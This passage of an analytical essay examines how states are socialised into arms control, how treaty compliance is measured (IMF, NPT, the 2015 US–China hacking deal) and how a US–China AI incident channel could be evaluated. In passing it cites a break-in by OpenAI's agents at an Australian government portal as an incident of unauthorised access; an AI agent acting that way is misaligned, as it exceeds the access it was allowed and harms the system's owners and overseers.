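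Material pressure on China over its trade with Iran had mixed results in the same period. In 1997 Beijing privately promised Washington that it would stop selling Iran two types of anti-ship missile. It also gave up nuclear trade with Iran, largely because President Clinton offered to activate a dormant US-China nuclear cooperation agreement. Gill and Medeiros judge American pressure effective on nuclear trade but much less so on missiles. Chinese companies kept supplying technology that the government's promises did not clearly cover. China seems to have kept to the test moratorium more closely, at least in its first years, but this may be weak evidence for the strength of social influence, because a nuclear explosion is far easier to detect than a shipment of machine tools.

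### Learning or adaptation

A government adapts when it pursues the same aims by different means, and learns when it changes its aims or its beliefs about how the world works. A government that has only adapted will return to its old conduct once the incentives change. China's signing of the nuclear test ban treaty looks like adaptation. CISAC reports that China already had what it considered an effective nuclear force, wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth, and intended to keep its weapons reliable without tests. China also insisted that every state capable of testing join before the treaty took full effect. India refused, and the treaty's inspection system is still not in force, so China has received credit for signing without having to admit inspectors.

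China's later nuclear build-up is a harder test of Johnston's conclusions. For decades China had kept only enough weapons to retaliate. The American Spectator's *The Arms Controllers Are Back* attacks three scholars, Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, who attribute the expansion to fear of changes in American nuclear strategy. A larger arsenal doesn't break the test ban, which limits explosions, not warheads. But Washington has also accused China of a secret test in 2020, and The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* links the accusation to the dispute over what should follow New START. If the accusation is true, China appeared to comply while cheating where it expected nobody to notice, as a state would if it cared only about how others saw it.

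The build-up does little to weaken the finding on mimicking, since China still has its arms control specialists and still attends the meetings. It weakens the case for persuasion more, because a government convinced that states become safer by reassuring each other would be unlikely to expand its arsenal so quickly, or to build military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea. The most likely explanation is that the forum persuaded some diplomats, who later lost influence over decisions to soldiers and political leaders the forum had never reached.

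China was a novice in international institutions in 1980 and now hosts bodies of its own. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development without a vote. Basu describes a group of 80 countries and UN entities, led by China and Zambia, that promotes cooperation on AI skills and infrastructure. Early in 2026 the United States left two international groups that worked on internet freedom and cybersecurity training. *Pathways to Socialisation* (2022) studies China and Russia as states that try to socialise others, and cites earlier research in which influence runs both ways. A government that writes the rules has fewer reasons to copy others, although it may care more about its reputation with the countries it hopes to lead.

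### A counterpart for the safety institutes

China's work on AI safety began much as its arms control community did. Britain and the United States announced the first safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, and Chinese researchers soon wanted one of their own. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai bid for the role. In February 2025, China presented the result, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA's main purpose was to represent China abroad.

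The association closely fits the pattern of mimicking. At its launch, its representatives called it China's version of an AI safety institute, and its website appeared to exist only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff, budget or research teams of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. Several of its members test models, but they did so before it existed. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions.

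The arms control case suggests that an institution with little substance can gain some, but only if it has work to do. Frequent, technical negotiations made the Foreign Ministry's specialists indispensable in Beijing. CnAISDA has no comparable negotiations to prepare for. China is outside the international network of testing institutes, and the United States has put one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist. Singapore has nevertheless worked with the academy on testing models for weaknesses. Joint tests like these would give CnAISDA's experts something to report to their ministries.

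Chinese companies have also copied foreign commitments on AI risk. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to set risk thresholds at which they would take protective action. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and two more signed later. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry then wrote a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Some of them had not signed the Seoul commitments, and probably signed the domestic version because they could do so without seeming to submit to foreign rules. The signatures don't show that any company has delayed or changed an AI model.

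Mantilla's *Deflective Cooperation* offers a less hopeful explanation for institutions like CnAISDA. Governments under pressure to create a body may create a weak one to save face if they still disagree about its purpose. His theory comes from Cold War negotiations on conventional weapons. Mimicking and deflection look the same at first, but over the following years a copied institution should acquire specialists who argue for its purpose at home, while a deflecting one should stay weak, as its founders intended.

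There are a few signs that Chinese leaders' thinking has changed. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI whose official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated nearly the same list to a foreign audience in Shanghai 15 months later. Language used first at home and then abroad is better evidence of changed thinking than language meant only for foreigners. Singer and colleagues suggest that the association's experts may have influenced the leadership. Outsiders cannot confirm this, and Chinese leaders had their own reasons to worry as their companies' models improved.

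### Scientists as go-betweens

Unofficial meetings of experts come closest to the conditions in which Checkel found that persuasion occurred. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who have issued joint statements on existential risk. The conveners include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, has signed two of the statements. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing that has long discussed military AI with American think tanks.

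The closest precedent is the Pugwash conferences. In 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and the meetings continued for decades. In the 1960s American participants argued to Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed that argument when he met President Johnson in 1967, but five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The scientists probably helped, but Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign, because missile defence was expensive and they feared the American system.

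Chinese experts, like the Soviet scientists, depend on access to a few leaders. Xi has praised Yao's work in a public letter, and Xue's advisory role gives him direct access to the cabinet. But many Pugwash participants had worked on nuclear weapons, whereas most of the people who build frontier models work for competing companies. Chinese academics must also stay within the Party's priorities. When Fu announced CnAISDA, she defended open release, on which China's AI industry relies, against warnings from Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's AI panel. The experts agree on distant dangers but have not yet agreed on a restriction that would require either country to give something up now.

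### Socialising the United States

Most studies of socialization examine how newcomers come to resemble established powers. The United States helped to write many of the existing rules, so mimicking other states would change its position less. Status pressure is also weaker. Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments that feel insecure about their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly, and an administration that leaves international bodies by choice doesn't seem to want those bodies' approval.

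Even so, the United States does not ignore norms that it rejects. Finnemore and Sikkink noticed that it kept explaining why it needed landmines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary if it thought nobody objected. International norms mostly reach American policy through domestic politics, where campaigners use them to strengthen a minority position. In 1992 Congress voted for a moratorium on nuclear tests against President Bush's wishes, four years before the test-ban treaty existed. Campaigners can easily find supporters for foreign ideas in such an open system, but those supporters have to win votes. In China or the Soviet Union, leaders are harder to reach, but persuading them may be enough to change policy.

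American institutions can also outlast the enthusiasm that created them. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name in June 2025 but kept many of its functions, and a draft law in Congress would give it more power. China's arms control specialists have shown similar staying power. Trump's softer tone on AI in November 2026 is weaker evidence because it followed both two meetings with Xi and elections in which AI was an issue and his party lost both houses of Congress.

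Public shaming is a risky way to influence the American or Chinese government. Adrian Gallagher, writing about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, notes that naming and shaming sometimes helps but has often failed, and that in some cases abuses have increased. It worked on China over the test ban in 1996, apparently because the critics included countries whose respect China wanted and because China could satisfy them with one definite act. Neither condition holds when the United States and China criticise each other's AI policies.

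Both governments are new to this work, as Ukraine's officials were to theirs in the 1990s. Neither has much experience of reporting AI accidents to a rival or checking a training run, so the officials who take on these jobs will have fewer fixed opinions than nuclear negotiators had. If a dozen technical officials from the two countries met every few months to compare accident reports, they would be in much the same position as the Council of Europe's working group on nationality. The current dialogue takes place alongside disputes over tariffs and chips, so its conditions are closer to those of the committee on minorities.

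## Judging whether a state's conduct has changed

Even if regular meetings did win over officials on both sides, each government would still have to find out whether anything had changed outside the meetings. Compliance records are the obvious evidence, but a good record may only show that a rule was easy to keep. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nations observe almost all their obligations "almost all of the time", a remark other lawyers often repeat. Armies have kept the ban on blinding lasers, however, largely because they gave up little by doing so. To judge a rule's effect, an evaluator has to estimate what the state would have done without it.

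### Two readings of a good record

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) pointed out that nobody had supplied evidence for Henkin's claim that states nearly always keep their international obligations, and doubted that anyone could. A researcher would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is equally hard to test. Chayes and Chayes therefore adopted the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and explained why they found it plausible.

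One view is that states usually keep their treaties, for three reasons. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so ministries follow the existing rule unless someone makes a strong case for breaking it. Governments also shape treaties to suit their interests, which they sometimes discover during the negotiations. Finally, officials feel bound by law, and foreign ministries would hardly spend years arguing over a treaty's wording if they expected everyone to ignore it. On this view, most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and the best response is help and discussion rather than punishment.

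Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high but questioned whether this shows that treaties change what states do. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her own orchestras may now be playing easier pieces. High compliance can likewise mean that governments chose easy commitments, since they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

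Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting and so need heavier punishment. In their example, two states begin with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a state that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

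Their historical cases mostly fit. The SALT agreements of the 1970s had no enforcement provisions and demanded little. The first froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, and the second would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in CFCs came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. World trade rules, by contrast, became much more demanding in the 1990s, and governments strengthened the penalties at the same time. Before then, a state could veto a ruling against itself, and members had authorised retaliation only once. Under the new rules, retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

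Downs and colleagues also found deliberate cheating where a treaty did demand a lot. The naval treaty of 1922 limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones weighed closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. The navies knew how much their own ships weighed, so vague wording and weak administration do not explain these breaches.

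The agreements that ended the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The INF Treaty and START required deep arms cuts without any formal enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That is more convincing for START, signed in 1991, than for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987.

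Both schools expect the United States and China to keep the commitments they have made on AI so far, because neither government has to give up much to keep a human in control of nuclear launches. A record of compliance would therefore not show which school is right. They disagree about a cap on training. Chayes and Chayes would expect most problems to be misunderstandings that officials could settle, whereas Downs and colleagues would expect cheating unless the penalties matched the temptation.

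### Whether treaties constrain states or screen them

The argument stayed largely theoretical until political scientists tested it on a commitment made by members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement undertake not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday foreign transactions. Between 1967 and 1997, governments that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the years on record, compared with 76% for those that had not. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, after allowing for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth and borrowing from the IMF.

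Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined how states behaved before they signed the IMF's Article VIII, which limits restrictions on current international payments. About four years before signing, the share that imposed restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and from then until they signed, states behaved much like those that had already signed. The IMF usually urges a member to accept the article only after it has lifted its restrictions, so the article may work mainly as a screen that lets in governments that have already reformed.

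Researchers can correct for such differences if they can measure them, but nobody can directly measure a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein used a statistical model that jointly estimates which states sign, which signatories impose restrictions, and which non-signatories do. If states that signed more readily than their circumstances predicted also restricted payments less than predicted, the model attributes both to a hidden cause. Von Stein found evidence of such a cause. With this correction, the article's effect fell to 13 points in the first year after a state lifted its restrictions, and almost disappeared after that. Depending on the year, selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect the ordinary method had found.

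Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and constrain them after they sign. A government that intends to keep a promise may still be tempted to break it when the economy worsens, and having signed may then hold it back. Reform before signing could also be an effect of the treaty if governments reform because they plan to sign.

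They also objected to the statistics. One variable in von Stein's model almost perfectly identified which states had already signed, and in that situation the method cannot produce a correct estimate. When they removed the correction for hidden causes and nothing else, the estimated effect one year after the last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a state last restricted payments.

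Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which compares each signatory with a non-signatory that resembled it before it signed. They had 66 signatories and could match them against 1,634 six-year periods in which other states, or the same states much earlier, had not signed. They required each pair to have the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and to be similar in wealth, trade and other respects. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

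| Study | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions because of signing |
|---|---|
| Simmons, 2000 | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein | 13 points in the first year after lifting restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

The last figure has a margin of error from about 4 to 43 points, so the effect could be small or very large. Matching also cannot correct for factors nobody measured. Simmons and Hopkins used membership of the world trade system, openness to foreign capital and democracy as rough signs of a government's commitment to reform. But if a new finance minister decides to lift restrictions and accept the article in the same year, data from the previous four years will not show that commitment.

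The two sides agree that signing probably had some effect at first, but they disagree about how large it was and how long it lasted, even with three decades of data on a promise that outsiders could easily check. Evaluators of an AI agreement will have far less data. They can still use von Stein's finding about the years before signing, because comparing only the year before an agreement with the year after would miss any change that happened earlier.

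### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed

In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. More than 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only one to have left. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, sets out the argument over how much credit the treaty deserves. The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because he may have been too pessimistic.

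Supporters of the treaty argue that its inspections raise the risk of discovery, and that the operators of nuclear power stations lobby their governments to stay in good standing. Sceptics reply that most members never wanted a bomb, and can point to Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea, which all secretly pursued nuclear weapons or related work while members. In 1991 Iraq had a complete weapon design and 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than enough for a bomb by the inspectors' own measure. If inspections discouraged other governments from starting, however, historians would have no weapons programme to find. CSIS judges that the treaty probably made proliferation harder to carry out and easier to stop.

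Statistical studies have disagreed too. Of 13 that looked for a link between NPT membership and proliferation, six found that members were less likely to seek weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear link. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains the most careful attempt, made by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then paired members with non-members that were similar in that and other respects. In the matched sample, the yearly chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

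The difference grows over time. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance that a state pursues weapons at some point in ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50% for a non-member,

1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11% for a member.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of constant risk. If a tenth of the non-members had a yearly risk of 66.5% and the rest had none, the average in the first year would still be 6.65%, but only about 10% of non-members would have pursued weapons after ten years, because all the ambitious ones would have started early. The real distribution is probably somewhere between these extremes. The calculation also treats the yearly figure as the chance of starting a programme, so it would exaggerate the risk if the figure included years in which an existing programme continued.

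The more serious objection is that Fuhrmann and Lupu could match countries only on what they could observe. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide the fact. CSIS distinguishes three groups that look the same in the data: states that never wanted weapons, states that wanted them but joined under pressure, and states whose later leaders regretted joining.

A made-up example shows how large the hidden difference would have to be. Suppose the treaty has no effect, so that, whether or not they are members, states without nuclear ambitions have a 0.5% yearly chance of pursuing weapons and secretly ambitious states have a 15% chance. To produce Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures, about 4% of the members and 42% of the matched non-members would have to be secretly ambitious. That is a big gap between countries that resemble each other in everything the researchers measured. Fuhrmann and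 Lupu's tests also suggested that only a large hidden difference would reverse their result. It is reasonable to conclude that the treaty reduced proliferation, though probably by less than the raw figures suggest.

Nobody could repeat this study for AI. Fuhrmann and Lupu compared many countries over decades, but only two states have large AI programmes, so an agreement between them would leave no similar country outside it for comparison.

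### Pooling the studies

Another approach is to combine the evidence on many treaties. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 study they published with colleagues, which collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the 82 of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security showed no measurable effect overall. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences if they ignore them.

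The researchers also found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. This supports Downs and colleagues against Chayes and Chayes, who put much of their hope in those procedures. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also tended to do better.

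In the published plan for the study, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) expected to find no randomised trials, because nobody can randomly assign treaties to countries. The pooled studies therefore have the same selection problem as the work on the IMF, and pooling them does not remove it. For example, governments may accept enforcement clauses mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, in which case the clauses would look effective even if nobody ever used them.

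Pooling also puts outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows on one scale. The researchers converted each result into a statistic that divides the estimated effect by its margin of error, so a small effect measured in 150 countries can score as high as a large effect in 20. The finding that treaties had the most effect at signing also has two possible explanations. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that governments influence one another during negotiations, but von Stein's reforming governments would produce the same pattern if they signed just as their reforms took hold.

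The title of Poirier and Hoffman's summary is also too strong. They acknowledge in the text that many treaties may lack rigorous studies, and the 224 studies they reviewed cover very few of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. Their review included only treaties with more than two parties, so the pooled result leaves out the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedents for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The category of transparency measures also does not distinguish a yearly report to a UN committee from an X-ray scanner at a missile factory. The study is a good reason to doubt that an AI treaty without penalties would do much, but it does not show that inspection is useless.

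### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already made an agreement about conduct in computer networks, and outsiders could partly measure whether they kept it. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its companies compete. They did not mention spying for national security, which both governments continued. They also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, but each government could verify compliance only through what it could detect itself.

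Early evidence of whether the agreement had worked was mixed. FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins, reviewed 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed to be based in China. In June 2016 it reported that the number of networks these groups were inside had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But in the three weeks after the agreement was announced, another security company, CrowdStrike, had detected Chinese attempts to enter seven American technology and drug companies, the first of them the day after the announcement.

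The main difficulty with crediting the agreement for the decline is the timing. By FireEye's count, the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. It also extended to victims in 25 other countries, to which China had made no such promise at the time. An evaluator who compared only September 2015 with June 2016 would have missed both facts.

Several other explanations fit the earlier date:

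- In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, and in the summer of 2015 officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.
- Xi was reorganising the army and running a campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to earn money on the side.
- Security companies were publishing details of Chinese operations, which forced the hackers to abandon their tools.
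- Better hackers at the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, took over some of the army's work, and investigators may have detected fewer of their break-ins.

If the last explanation accounts for most of the fall, China's conduct changed less than FireEye's figures suggest. The first explanation is more favourable to diplomacy, though the credit goes to the threat of sanctions, which may have produced both the promise and some of the restraint. The promise could still have helped by giving Xi a reason to discipline his own agencies, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

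The measurements also did not match the rule, because the agreement banned theft for commercial advantage and FireEye counted break-ins whatever their purpose. A hacker who copies the design of a jet engine may be working for the air force, for an aircraft manufacturer or for both. China could therefore have complied with the agreement while breaking into many companies, or violated it with only a few intrusions. Chayes and Chayes describe a similar mismatch in whaling, where states kept to their quotas but whale numbers still fell because the quotas were too high.

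In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped dramatically after it. A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security. Britain joined the accusation, and China denied it. By then the United States was in a trade war with China and had a reason to publicise Chinese theft, but the prosecutors specified particular victims and methods.

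The most defensible judgement is that Chinese commercial hacking fell for a few years, that American pressure contributed, and that the agreement itself had a small or temporary effect. Nobody can be more precise, partly because the two governments never agreed on what to count.

### Planning the evaluation before signing

Governments could avoid some of these arguments over an AI agreement by deciding in advance how to judge it. They need to record a baseline, choose conduct that requires a state to give something up, write down what would probably have happened without the agreement, and set a review date. The US–China channel for reporting AI incidents is a good place to try this, because in mid-November 2026 the two governments were still working out its details.

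For the baseline, evaluators should list the serious AI incidents of the year before the announcement and note when and how the other government learned of each. The list should stop at August 2026, because either government may have changed its conduct while preparing for the September summit. Without an official definition of an incident, evaluators could keep two lists, one for unauthorised access and one for serious harm, the two thresholds that specialists have suggested. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at an Australian government portal, for example, belongs on the first list but perhaps not the second.

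The number of messages sent through the channel would be a poor measure, because a government gives up nothing by sending a test message or a notice about an accident that is already in the newspapers. It does give something up when it reports an accident that its rival would not otherwise have discovered, or when it passes a law that makes its own companies report to it. It would give up still more by reporting on a military laboratory.

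A lack of reports through the channel is harder to interpret, because there may have been no incidents or the governments may have hidden them. Some hidden accidents eventually become public through leaks, court cases or the work of security researchers. A year after the channel opens, evaluators could list the incidents revealed in these ways and check how many the responsible government had already reported. This would miss accidents that stay secret, but it does not rely on either government's own account.

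The third task is to estimate what would have happened without the channel. American companies already publish some incidents voluntarily, and US state laws require them to disclose others, so reporting to China might increase even without the channel. One way to estimate the channel's effect is to compare reporting to China with reporting to countries that have no channel. The numbers in this table are invented.

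| | Incidents affecting China that the US reported promptly | Incidents affecting countries without a channel that the US reported promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Year before | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Year after | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Change | +40 points | +30 points |

Reporting to China rose by 40 points, but reporting to the other countries rose by 30. If reporting to China would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the channel added only 10 points. With ten incidents a year, that is one incident, which could easily be chance. The comparison would also understate the channel's effect if officials who became used to warning Beijing began to warn the other countries too.

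The first review could take place a year after the channel starts working and the second after four years. A later review is useful because the evidence looked excellent in 2016, nine months after the agreement on hacking, but the main accusations came more than three years after the agreement. The governments should also agree beforehand what would count as failure. For instance, they might decide to move the channel out of the trade talks and give it to technical officials if, by the first review, neither has reported anything the other did not already know. Otherwise a government could declare success to gain credit, or declare a breach to justify leaving, whatever the record.

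Intelligence agencies will know about incidents that outsiders do not, so each government will probably make a private assessment as well as a public one. Because there will be so few cases, both should look beyond the totals to how officials handled each incident. Assessors could find out who drafted the warning, which company or ministry objected, and why the government sent it. The best evidence that the rule had changed the state's conduct would be an accident that officials wanted to keep quiet but reported because the rule required it.
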